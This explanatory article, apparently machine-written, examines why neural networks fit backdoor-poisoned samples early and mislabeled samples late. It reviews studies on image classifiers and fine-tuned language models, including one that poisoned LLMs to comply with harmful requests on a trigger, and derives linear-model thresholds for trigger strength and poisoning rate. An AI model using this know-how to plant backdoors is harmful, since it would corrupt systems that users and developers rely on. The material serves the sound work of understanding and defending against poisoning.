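# Why neural networks learn backdoor samples before clean ones but mislabeled samples after them

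## Wrong labels, triggers and the order in which a network learns

Neural networks learn to classify images from labeled examples, and large collections of these examples contain wrong labels. Most of the wrong labels are annotators' mistakes, but some are deliberate. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a chosen pattern to a small share of the training images and usually changes their labels too. The trained network then behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's label to any image with the pattern. Networks tend to fit annotators' mistakes late in training, after the correctly labeled images, but they often fit backdoor images before everything else, even though most of those also have wrong labels.

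CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 50,000 small color training images in ten classes, 5,000 to a class. Suppose that 5,000 randomly chosen pictures of dogs, ships, trucks and so on are labeled "airplane". Judging by the experiments on label noise below, a network will get most of the other 45,000 images right well before it fits the false airplanes. Now suppose that the 5,000 pictures keep their false labels but each is also stamped with the same small grid pattern. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the images altered in this way, and its error on the altered images fell almost to zero within two passes through the data.

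### Basic terms

A classifier gives each class a probability. Its *training loss* on an image measures how little probability, p, it gives to the label recorded for that image. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p. If the network has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, p is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. When p reaches 0.99, the loss is 0.01. The loss depends on the recorded label even when that label is wrong, so a low loss on a dog labeled "airplane" means that the network classifies the dog as an airplane.

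Training lowers the loss through a series of small *gradient steps*. In each step, the training program computes a gradient for every image in a batch, which is the direction of change in the network's weights that would raise that image's loss fastest. It then averages these gradients and shifts the weights a short way in the opposite direction. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set, which takes 500 steps on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 images. A network that reaches low loss after two epochs has used each image only twice.

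A *clean sample* is a training example with its correct label and no added pattern. A *mislabeled sample* has a wrong label and no added pattern, and a dataset with many of them has *label noise*. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), sets out the common terms for backdoor attacks. The pattern an attacker adds is the *trigger*, a training example that carries it is a *poisoned sample*, and the label the attacker wants is the *target label*. A trigger can be a patch of pixels in one corner, a second image blended faintly over the whole picture, or a slight warping of the picture. Some attacks give every sample its own version of the trigger.

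The *poisoning rate* is the share of all training samples that carry the trigger, 10 percent in the CIFAR-10 example. Some studies instead give the share within one class. For example, Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, poisoned 5 percent of one CIFAR-10 class, which is 250 samples, or about 0.5 percent of the training set. The *attack success rate* is the share of test images with the trigger that the trained network classifies as the target label.

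In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, here real airplanes, so every label is correct and checking images against labels won't reveal the attack. Because these attacks use a trigger without a false label, they help show which of the two matters. However, a network can fit a real airplane with a trigger simply by recognizing the airplane, so the inventors of the attack first distorted the images to make the network rely more on the trigger.

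### Correct labels before wrong ones

The study of learning order began with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which showed that ordinary convolutional networks easily fit a training set with entirely random labels, even when random noise replaces the images. Networks that can memorize random labels might also be memorizing real data.

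Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested that possibility in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, after replacing between 20 and 80 percent of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the noisy training set became high, then declined as the networks fit the random labels. They concluded that networks learn simple, general patterns first and fit noise afterwards. As the networks fit the noise, the share of images for which a tiny change flips the predicted class also rose steeply, which suggests that fitting the noise required a more complicated function.

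In another experiment, the researchers trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. The network classified many real images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When noise replaced the images, the differences in how often each example was classified correctly were no larger than chance would produce. Real datasets therefore contain "easy examples", which fit a pattern the network finds within the first epoch.

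Arpit and colleagues inferred the order from overall accuracy curves, while later work tracked clean and mislabeled samples separately. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, shuffled the labels of 25, 50 or 75 percent of MNIST and found that the network learned the untouched labels faster than the corrupted ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Early in training, their network predicted the true class of many mislabeled images, so those images had a high loss because the predictions disagreed with the assigned labels. The network switched to predicting the wrong labels only later.

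Random flips spread errors over all the classes, whereas the images falsely labeled as airplanes all end up in one class. Shen and Sanghavi tested a case closer to this, with systematic errors that give every mislabeled image of a given class the same wrong label. Even with 40 percent of labels wrong in this way, accuracy in the early epochs was higher on the clean samples than on the mislabeled ones.

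This order is the basis of *small-loss selection*, which means training only on the samples with the lowest current loss because they are probably labeled correctly. Shen and Sanghavi's version trains a network, keeps a fixed fraction of samples with the lowest loss, retrains on those and repeats. The idea is still widely used. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it a cornerstone of methods for noisy labels, but also lists weaknesses, such as the need to know the noise rate in advance. If poisoned samples reach low loss first, the same rule selects them for training.

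### Three candidate explanations

The simplest explanation is that all poisoned samples share one trigger, so a single rule, "this pattern means airplane", fits all 5,000 of them. No such rule exists for mislabeled samples. Nothing in the images distinguishes a dog labeled "airplane" from a dog labeled "dog", so the network has to store each exception separately. Li, Koren and colleagues argue similarly that the attack adds an explicit correlation between trigger and target class, and that an attacker cannot avoid this because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a weak attack. The number of poisoned samples also matters. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent in a ten-class dataset, they are as numerous as a whole class, and the trigger is the same in every image.

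*Gradient coherence*, the degree to which different samples push the weights in the same direction, can explain the learning order in terms of individual training steps. Suppose m samples have gradients of length ℓ that sum to g, and training takes a small step of size η against g. To a first approximation, the total loss falls by η‖g‖², where ‖g‖² is mℓ² if the gradients are mutually perpendicular and m²ℓ² if they are identical. Each sample's loss therefore falls by ηℓ² in the perpendicular case and ηmℓ² in the identical one, because samples with matching gradients reduce one another's loss. Chatterjee used this to explain why networks learn correctly labeled samples first. Correctly labeled images of a class resemble one another, so their gradients tend to align, while the gradients of mislabeled images point in scattered directions.

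The gradients of poisoned samples may align even more strongly. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defenses, attributes this to the fact that poisoned samples all move toward one class, while clean samples move toward many. That alone would apply equally to 5,000 mislabeled airplanes without a trigger, so an explanation based on gradient coherence must also involve the trigger to account for the difference between the two cases. It must also allow for the clean samples, whose gradients enter the same total. A clean dog image pushes the network toward "dog" and so works against a dog image with a trigger, at least until the network can tell the two apart.

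*Feature simplicity* concerns how easily a network can read the trigger from the image. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten zero or one to a picture of an automobile or a truck, so that either half of the image predicted the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Similarly, one linear filter can detect a patch in a fixed position, whereas recognizing an airplane takes much more. The parallel is limited because the digit predicted the label of every image, whereas a trigger appears in a tenth of the images or fewer and does not help with the rest. Shah and colleagues also examined what a network relies on after training,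 which need not be what it learned first.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart when the attacker varies the trigger. The table gives the prediction of each one taken by itself.

| Change to the attack | One shared trigger | Gradient coherence | Feature simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated trigger for every sample | Poisoned samples come late, like mislabeled ones | Large slowdown; only the common label still aligns the gradients | Large slowdown, unless the triggers have some simple property in common |
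| A fainter trigger | No change while the network can still detect it | Gradual slowdown | Slowdown once image content begins to hide the trigger |
| Fewer poisoned samples | Slowdown, since fewer samples share the rule | Slowdown roughly in proportion to their number | Little change, since the pattern is as simple as before |

The first change requires triggers that are unrelated to one another. Many attacks with sample-specific triggers generate them all by one procedure, and a network could learn to recognize traces of that procedure as a shared trigger. Bright patches of random shape are a similar exception under a simplicity account, because the presence of a bright patch may itself be easy to detect.

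The coherence prediction for a fainter trigger is clearest in a linear model, where each sample's gradient is proportional to its input, so halving the trigger's brightness halves its contribution to the gradient. The simplicity prediction depends on the definition of simplicity. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in the boundary, and fading the trigger does not change that number, so by their measure a faint trigger is as simple as a bold one. But fading narrows the gap between the two sides of the boundary, and natural variation among images can fill it.

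A stronger trigger can also make up for fewer poisoned samples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small mathematical model in which the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class with a trigger of strength α. If the model's features stay fixed, the attack's success depends on πα², so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If a feature adapts to the data, success depends on πα⁴, and a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough. These formulas describe the trained model and don't cover the order in which it learns. But they suggest that experiments on trigger strength need to hold the number of poisoned samples fixed, and that experiments on the number of poisoned samples need to hold trigger strength fixed.

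The three accounts can all be true. A trigger shared across the data could make the gradients coherent during training, and its simplicity may determine whether it does. Chatterjee points out that a network with random starting weights treats images as similar when they are alike pixel by pixel, but does not recognize a shifted copy of an image as similar to the original in this way. A fixed patch would thus align the gradients from the first step. A trigger that every sample shares but that only a trained network could detect would align them later, or too late for the backdoor samples to overtake the clean ones. On this reading, an experiment that removes the reversal has broken a link between the shared trigger and early learning, but we would still need to determine which link.

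### What "learned first" can mean

Studies measure learning in different ways, and the choice of measure can change the order they report. Li, Koren and colleagues plot the average loss of each group. Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Sanghavi plot the share of samples the network predicts correctly. Others look at confidence, the highest probability the network assigns to any class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relates confidence to the entropy, or spread, of the output probabilities.

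Average loss, accuracy and typical confidence can rank two groups of samples differently. Suppose nine tenths of group A have a loss of 0.01 and the remaining tenth a loss of 5, while every sample in group B has a loss of 0.5. The average losses are almost equal, at 0.51 for group A and 0.50 for group B. Group B has the higher accuracy, because a loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61, so the network predicts all of group B correctly but only 90 percent of group A. Yet the network is far more confident on most of group A, where the probability is 0.99.

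Real groups have such tails. Li, Koren and colleagues caution that some poisoned samples keep a high loss while the average is low, and a clean dataset always includes difficult images that keep its average up. The poisoned average can therefore fall first even if the network doesn't learn every poisoned sample before every clean one. Another weakness of confidence is that it ignores the recorded label, so a network that is certain a mislabeled dog is a dog has high confidence and high loss on the same image. The attack success rate measures how often the trigger works on new images. A network could in principle memorize a poisoned training image without learning the trigger, and the success rate would then stay low while the training loss fell.

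## What recorded loss curves show about which samples are fit first

The main evidence that networks fit poisoned samples first comes from Li and colleagues, who tracked the average loss of clean and poisoned samples separately under nine attacks. For each attack, they poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, and trained a WideResNet-16-1, a narrow convolutional network with 16 layers. They did not use *data augmentation*, the common practice of randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering each image every time the network sees it. The poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss in the first few epochs under all nine attacks, and was almost zero after two epochs under six of them.

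Those six attacks use very different triggers. BadNets, the simplest, stamps the same small grid on every image, while Blend mixes a fixed pattern of random pixels into the whole image. Dynamic gives each image a different trigger, but one generator produces them all, so they may share traces of it. The three slower attacks were SIG, which adds a faint wave of light and dark stripes to the image, and FC and LBA, which use optimization to find changes that affect the network's internal features.

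False labels do not explain why the network fit some attacks' samples faster than others. SIG and another attack, CL, are both clean-label attacks, so their samples are correctly labeled, yet the network fit the CL samples within two epochs and took longer to fit the SIG samples. CL also distorts the images to make the network rely more on the grid trigger.

Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster, with strength measured by attack success rate. Their success rates only weakly support this. Networks were slow to learn FC, which had the lowest success rate of the nine attacks, at 88.5 percent. But they were also slow to learn SIG and LBA, which had success rates of 99.5 and 99.1 percent, close to the 99.8 percent of CL, which they learned fast. The number of poisoned samples had a clearer effect. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of BadNets from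 1 to 5 and then 10 percent, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster each time.

### A network that fit the clean samples first

Shen and Sanghavi had recorded the opposite order three years earlier. They trained a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, which carried a watermark and a false label, and compared the network's accuracy on clean and poisoned images after each epoch. Early in training, the network was more accurate on the clean images.

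The backdoor still worked. In the same authors' experiments with watermarks shaped like an X or an L, normally trained networks assigned 96 to 98 percent of watermarked test images to the target class. This weakens the argument by Li and colleagues that fast learning is a basic requirement of a successful attack. Their own results also weaken it, because four of the six attacks they tested at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent (250 images) still succeeded almost every time. The network has to learn the trigger by the end of training, but it doesn't have to learn it first.

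Li and colleagues comment that Shen and Sanghavi studied only simple BadNets attacks. That can't fully explain the different results, because BadNets was one of the six fast attacks in Li and colleagues' own experiment. A more obvious difference is that Li and colleagues used 20 times as many poisoned images as Shen and Sanghavi.

Shen and Sanghavi measured accuracy and Li and colleagues measured loss, but this difference is unlikely to explain their disagreement by itself. When Shen and Sanghavi used small-loss selection to discard the 2 percent of samples with the highest loss, the attack success rate fell to between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. That could hardly have happened unless many watermarked images had a high loss early in training.

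### Trigger strength and data augmentation

*BackdoorBench* trained a PreAct-ResNet18, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 under BadNets, SIG and Blended (its name for Blend). The experiments first varied the poisoning rate, then fixed it at 10 percent and varied the opacity of the blended pattern and the amplitude of the SIG stripes. In most cases the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss, and it fell faster still with more poisoned samples or a stronger trigger. The paper links this to the poisoned samples' larger and more consistent gradients.

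The exception was BadNets, whose poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, even though the trained network responded to the trigger on most test images. The authors suggest that the patch is too small to survive augmentation. Li and colleagues had left augmentation out of their attack experiments because it hinders the backdoor.

A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. A common form of augmentation adds a 4-pixel border around a 32-by-32 image and then cuts out a 32-by-32 window at random, which gives the window nine possible positions in each direction. If the trigger is a 3-by-3 patch in one corner, five of those positions keep its full height or width and two remove it entirely. The whole patch therefore survives in 25 of the 81 possible crops (31 percent), and none of it survives in 32 (40 percent).

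A crop that removes the patch leaves an ordinary dog labeled "airplane", which is a mislabeled sample. Suppose the network has learned the trigger perfectly, with a loss of 0.01 when any of the patch is visible and 5 when none is. Its average loss on the poisoned samples would still be about 2, only slightly below an untrained network's 2.3. Yet the attack would succeed on nearly every test image, because test images aren't cropped. So if the loss was recorded on augmented images, a slowly falling loss for BadNets doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned the trigger slowly. The Blended and SIG triggers cover the whole image, so most of the trigger survives any crop.

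*BackdoorBench* also contains weak evidence that augmentation changes what the network learns about a patch. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the top right corner could activate a backdoor trained with a patch in the top left corner, but patches in the bottom corners could not. Random horizontal flips during training would have this effect, but the pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

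### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The table lists the settings behind the conflicting results, all of them on CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | Network | Poisoned samples | Trigger | Augmentation | Measure | Fit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, BadNets | WideResNet-16-1 | 5,000 | Small grid | None | Average loss | Poisoned |
| Li and colleagues, Blend | WideResNet-16-1 | 5,000 | Pattern over whole image | None | Average loss | Poisoned |
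| Shen and Sanghavi | 16-layer WideResNet | 250 | Watermark | None reported | Accuracy | Clean |
| *BackdoorBench*, BadNets | PreAct-ResNet18 | Varied | Small patch | Yes | Average loss | Clean |
| *BackdoorBench*, Blended and SIG | PreAct-ResNet18 | Varied, up to 5,000 | Pattern over whole image | Yes | Average loss | Poisoned in most cases |

The conflicting experiments all differ from one another in more than one respect. Shen and Sanghavi's experiment differs from Li and colleagues' BadNets experiment in the number of poisoned samples, the trigger shape and the measure used, and possibly in network width. The two BadNets experiments differ in network and augmentation, and perhaps in patch size. Training the same network on the same BadNets images with and without augmentation would directly test the explanation in *BackdoorBench*.

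The number of poisoned samples is the best-supported cause, because Li and colleagues and *BackdoorBench* both varied it while keeping the attack the same, and both found that more poisoned samples meant faster learning. These results establish only the direction of the effect. The point at which the order flips remains uncertain, because the lowest rate at which Li and colleagues plotted the loss was 1 percent, or 500 images, which is twice Shen and Sanghavi's number. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measures how steeply the loss on backdoor samples drops as a model gradually incorporates them. It finds that an attack's success depends on the fraction of poisoned samples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model, all of which may differ between the experiments in the table.

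In a dataset of fixed size, adding poisoned samples also raises their share. With 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a batch of 256 contains 1.3 of them on average, whereas with 5,000 it contains about 26. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) examines the effects of number and share separately in large language models. Already capable models were fine-tuned, or trained further, on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples a model encountered. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, the amount of clean data mixed in made very little difference.

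These results measure whether the attack succeeds, not the order of learning, but a similar rule in image networks would help explain the reversal. Suppose a network must train on 250 poisoned images before it learns a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, it will have trained on only 2,250 clean images by then. At 0.5 percent, it will have trained on 49,750, almost a full epoch, and may already classify many of them correctly. The network could therefore learn the same trigger before the clean task at the higher rate and after it at the lower rate.

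### What the average loss hides

Part of the early gap between the curves can arise before the network has learned to detect the trigger. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 images from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes and labels them "airplane". One fifth of the training set now has that label, and each of the other classes has shrunk to about 8.9 percent. A network that has learned only these label frequencies has a loss of 1.61 on every poisoned sample and an average of about 2.33 on the clean ones. With 250 poisoned images, the same calculation gives a gap of only 0.05. Mislabeled samples that all share one wrong label would show the same gap, so a small early gap is weak evidence that the network has learned the trigger. A loss near zero on the poisoned samples is stronger evidence, because label frequencies alone cannot produce it.

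*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that models fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples could fail to learn a backdoor, yet the same examples produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The effect appeared in language models and in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues explain it with a toy model in which the poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves, and the clean ones show that the trigger is what matters. For example, a network trained only on poisoned airplanes could reach zero loss by labeling every image an airplane. The loss curve for poisoned examples is therefore informative only alongside the clean curve or the attack success rate. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the clean loss was also falling, which rules out that shortcut.

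The average can also hide poisoned samples that the network fits late. If 50 of 5,000 samples have a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of zero, the average is only 0.05. Those 50 could matter, since Li and colleagues report that some strong attacks, including Dynamic, succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples.

Individual clean samples can also have very low loss. Li and colleagues trained networks normally on data poisoned with BadNets and, after 20 epochs, picked out the 1 percent of samples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, only 26 percent of these were poisoned, compared with the 10 percent expected from a random choice. The figure was 21 percent on a subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, but 89 percent on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset. By epoch 20, many clean samples also have a loss close to zero, so tiny differences determine which samples rank lowest. It may therefore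 be easy to tell from the losses which group the network learned first after two epochs, but hard after 20.

*BackdoorBench* reports an even sharper contrast for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The test used a filter designed by Li and colleagues, which is meant to widen the loss gap before selecting the 500 samples with the lowest loss. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, all 500 were clean, and at 10 percent, all 500 were poisoned. The doubled number of poisoned samples may not be the only cause. If the rate refers to the whole training set, 5 percent leaves half the images in the target class, airplanes, without a trigger, while 10 percent puts the trigger on all 5,000. At 10 percent, the network would then have no ordinary airplanes to learn from, and the trigger would identify the class perfectly.

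The same researchers also counted how often a network correctly predicted a sample's assigned label in one epoch but not in the next. Under the Blended attack, poisoned samples had fewer of these reversals than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were both high enough. So with a weaker attack, a network may fit many poisoned samples early but not stably.

### Fine-tuned language models

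The image networks above start from random weights. A pretrained language model already contains a lot of information useful for its task, which could help it fit the clean samples first. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pretrained text model, to classify film reviews, news articles and offensive posts, with either meaningless words or a particular sentence structure as triggers. Usually, the model mainly learned the original task first and the trigger afterwards.

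Zhu and colleagues' evidence comes largely from cutting training short. When they reduced the number of epochs from ten to two or one, or lowered the learning rate, the attack success rate usually fell sharply while accuracy on clean text changed little. Limiting how much of the model could change during training had a similar effect. In one experiment with word triggers in film reviews, a tighter limit cut the attack success rate from 97 to 8 percent, while accuracy fell only from 94.5 to 93.7 percent. However, the model still learned the sentence-structure trigger in news articles during short training runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewriting the articles changed them so much that the trigger became easy to learn, which would fit the effect of trigger strength in images.

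Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, report the opposite order on the same film reviews. They trained BERT-base, a close relative of RoBERTa, with either rare letter strings such as "cf" or a fixed sentence as the trigger. They split the model's outputs into one part that varies smoothly with the input and one that varies rapidly, and tracked how far each was from the correct answer. The error in the smooth part fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly for poisoned samples, but declined gradually for clean ones.

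Wu and colleagues argue that networks learn smooth functions first and that the backdoor function is smoother than the clean one. However, their measurement is biased toward this conclusion because all poisoned samples have the same label. The correct output for those samples is a constant, which is perfectly smooth whatever the trigger looks like. Error does fall faster on the poisoned samples, but the measured smoothness may reflect the single target label as much as the trigger.

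The two findings are less contradictory than they look. If a model makes little progress on the trigger at first and then learns it abruptly, a short training run could end before the backdoor works, while the full curve would still show error falling more steeply on poisoned samples than on clean ones. The studies' measurements also differed, since Zhu and colleagues tested triggers on new text and Wu and colleagues tracked errors during training. Training from the same pretrained model and recording the loss on poisoned and clean samples at every step would test this explanation.

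More recent work on larger models adds details about timing but doesn't settle which samples are learned first. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a language model on 1,252 samples for three epochs, and the backdoor appeared at around step 250, near the end of the first epoch. That is early by the standards of image training, but a pretrained model can also learn a simple clean task within one epoch. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), models that take both images and text were trained with one trigger in the image and another in the text, and they consistently relied more on the text trigger. The speed at which a fine-tuned model learns a trigger may therefore depend on which kinds of input it already handles best, as well as on the size and number of the triggers.

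## Linear models of training and what a shared trigger changes in them

The recorded loss curves show that more poisoned samples and stronger triggers speed up the learning of a backdoor, but not how many samples or how strong a trigger it takes for a network to learn poisoned samples before clean ones. These thresholds are easy to calculate in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a class from the sign of the sum. A linear model is much simpler than an image network, but it also learns correct labels before random errors, so it can show what a trigger changes.

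### Why correct labels come first

Liu and colleagues proved in 2020 that a linear model learns correctly labeled points before mislabeled ones. Their data consist of two classes, each scattered around one of two opposite centers. The noise in any one direction is small, but over thousands of dimensions it adds up to much more than the distance between the centers. Each point is therefore mostly noise, and the noise in any two points is nearly perpendicular. Some points, chosen at random, have the wrong label.

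Each training step moves the weights along a sum of the inputs, each scaled by one minus the probability that the model gives to its recorded label. In a two-class problem, this factor is about 0.5 at the start of training, 0.01 for a sample the model has fit well, and 0.99 for a sample the model confidently assigns to the other class.

Since all the samples pull on the weights about equally at first, the noise mostly cancels out of the sum and the class centers remain. Mislabeled samples push the weights away from the right dividing line, but correctly labeled samples outnumber them, so overall the weights move toward it. If the noise is small enough, the share of mislabeled points whose true class the model predicts rises from about half to more than 99.99 percent, which means the model gets nearly all of their recorded labels wrong at this stage.

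As the model fits the correct samples, their contribution to the gradient shrinks, while that of the mislabeled samples grows. The gradient begins to point in directions unrelated to the classes, where the model can use each sample's noise to fit its wrong label. Liu and colleagues prove that the model eventually fits every label if it has enough dimensions. For 50,000 samples with 20 percent of labels wrong, it would need more than 40,000. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the theorem does not cover a linear model trained on the raw pixels, but image networks usually have far more than 40,000 weights.

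*On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, 2023) extends the argument to neural networks. The paper shows that in very wide networks with random starting weights, similar inputs have similar effects on the weights. In a two-class problem, changing a sample's label reverses the direction of its gradient. The gradients of the mislabeled samples therefore point in almost exactly the opposite direction to those of the clean samples from the same class.

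If 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the sum of the clean gradients is 1.5 times as long as the sum of the mislabeled ones. The two sums partly cancel, leaving the step that a perfectly labeled dataset would give at a fifth of the learning rate. As long as this holds, the loss on mislabeled samples rises.

The researchers observed this in a network that learned to tell handwritten sevens from nines with 40 percent of the labels flipped. Its error on the mislabeled samples rose from 50 percent toward 100 percent. Meanwhile, the ratio of the two gradients fell from about 1.5, reaching about 1 by the time the test error was lowest. After that, the network began to fit the wrong labels.

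The initial advantage of clean samples is larger with ten classes. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so fitting a correct label requires changing the output for the true class by 0.9, while fitting a wrong label requires changing it by only 0.1. At 40 percent noise, the ratio for that output starts at about 13.5. A convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both showed a clean advantage that shrank in this way.

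The cancellation depends on mislabeled images looking just like clean images of the same class. A trigger breaks that condition by giving the poisoned images a feature that no clean image has.

### Adding a trigger

The following calculation is original, although its data model resembles those of the studies in this section. Labels are +1 or −1. An input is μ for the positive class or −μ for the negative class, plus random noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, and S is the length of μ. A share η of all samples is mislabeled at random (η no longer stands for the step size). An attacker poisons a share π of all samples by taking inputs from the positive class, adding αv to each, and labeling them −1, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to μ and α is the strength of the trigger. The weights start at zero, and the model has no bias term (a constant added to its output).

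With zero weights, all samples pull equally, so the first step follows the average of label times input. Apart from noise, this product is μ for a clean sample, −μ for a mislabeled one and −μ − αv for a poisoned one. The average is

(1 − η − π)μ − ημ − π(μ + αv) = (1 − 2η − 2π)μ − παv.

A sample's *margin* is its label times the model's output. It is positive when the model predicts the recorded label, and a larger margin means a lower loss. After the first step, the average margins are proportional to these values:

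| Group | Average margin after one step |
|---|---|
| Clean | (1 − 2η − 2π)S² |
| Mislabeled | −(1 − 2η − 2π)S² |
| Poisoned | πα² − (1 − 2η − 2π)S² |

Each sample's margin also gains a small, roughly equal amount because the sample's own noise is part of the average. Margins have the same spread within each group, so the group with the highest average margin also has the highest accuracy and the lowest average loss. In this model, the learning order is therefore the same whether it is measured by margin, accuracy or loss.

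The poisoned samples lead if

πα² > 2(1 − 2η − 2π)S².

The left side measures how much the poisoned samples reinforce one another through the trigger. The right side has a factor of 2 because the trigger must first cancel the pull of the poisoned samples' image content toward their true class, and then give them the same margin as the clean samples.

Suppose S² = 4, which lets the best linear classifier get about 98 percent of clean inputs right, and there are no random labeling errors. For poisoned samples to be learned first, the trigger strength α must exceed 8 when 10 percent of samples are poisoned, and about 40 when 0.5 percent are. Li and colleagues and *BackdoorBench* observed an effect in the same direction when they varied the poisoning rate. A trigger of strength 20 is far above the first threshold and far below the second, so the model would learn poisoned samples first at the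 10 percent rate and last at the 0.5 percent rate.

Random labeling errors make the reversal easier because they weaken the pull of the clean samples but leave the trigger's effect unchanged. If another 20 percent of the samples are mislabeled, the threshold at a poisoning rate of 10 percent drops from 8 to about 5.7.

Without a trigger, α is zero and the poisoned samples have the same margin as the mislabeled ones. Giving them all the same wrong label does not raise their margin, because the model has no bias term. With one, the model could learn that −1 is the more common label, which is the two-class version of the label-frequency effect in the loss curves. That would lower the threshold at 10 percent only from 8 to about 7.9.

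### Why sharing matters

The same result follows from comparing gradients sample by sample. At the first step, a poisoned sample's margin is the average of the inner products between its gradient and the gradients of all samples, including its own. An inner product is positive if two gradients point in similar directions, and it grows with their lengths. At the threshold strength of 8, it averages S² + α² = 68 for two poisoned samples and −S² = −4 for a poisoned and a clean one. With 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean samples, the average is

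(5,000 × 68 − 45,000 × 4) / 50,000 = 3.2,

which equals the clean margin.

The agreement between any two poisoned samples can still look negligible. If the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, like CIFAR-10 images, most of each gradient is noise. The cosine between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, is then only about 0.02 for two poisoned samples and about 0.001 for two clean ones. The network learns the trigger first because the small agreement recurs across thousands of samples.

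Suppose instead that each poisoned sample has its own pattern, perpendicular to all the others. The term α² then appears only in a sample's inner product with itself, so πα² becomes α²/n, where n is the total number of samples. With 50,000 samples and a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the threshold rises from 8 to about 566.

No CIFAR-10 image could carry such a pattern. The standard deviation of a pixel value is about a quarter of its range, so changing every value from black to white would shift the image by only about 220 standard deviations. A linear model could still fit such samples eventually, but it would have to memorize them one at a time, as it does with mislabeled samples.

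In an intermediate case, where the attacker divides the 5,000 samples equally among ten perpendicular triggers, the threshold is about 25. If every sample has a different pattern but the average cosine between patterns is 0.25, the threshold is about 16, the same as for a single trigger of half the strength. An attack with sample-specific triggers can therefore still produce the reversal if its triggers are similar enough.

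If inputs may be very large, a model can learn a strong trigger from one sample, without other samples sharing it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can implant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The attacker picks a random direction, so that the sample has little in common with the clean data, and makes the sample large enough to tilt the classifier toward that direction. The size that guarantees success grows with the number of clean samples, although much smaller samples were enough in experiments on standard datasets.

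### Where simplicity comes in

A linear model can use any fixed direction equally well, so a checkerboard and a faint wave of the same total strength give the same threshold, as long as both are perpendicular to μ. The threshold depends on a trigger's strength and its overlap with μ, not on how complicated the pattern looks.

Poisoned samples can share a trigger that is too complex for a linear model to detect. Suppose the attacker adds αv to half of the poisoned samples and subtracts it from the other half, as if a pattern appeared in some photographs and its negative in others. The samples still share a rule, because the component along v is unusually large in magnitude in all of them. But the two halves' contributions along v cancel in the first training step, so the trigger gives the poisoned samples no advantage, however strong it is. A model that can square the component along v would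 detect both versions equally well.

A shared trigger therefore speeds up learning only if the model can turn it into matching gradients. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* gives a similar account of a network with a shallow branch attached to a deep one. It argues that the shallow branch captures poisoned samples first because their gradients are consistent, and that the branch's simple structure makes the capture fast. An attention mechanism then amplifies the effect.

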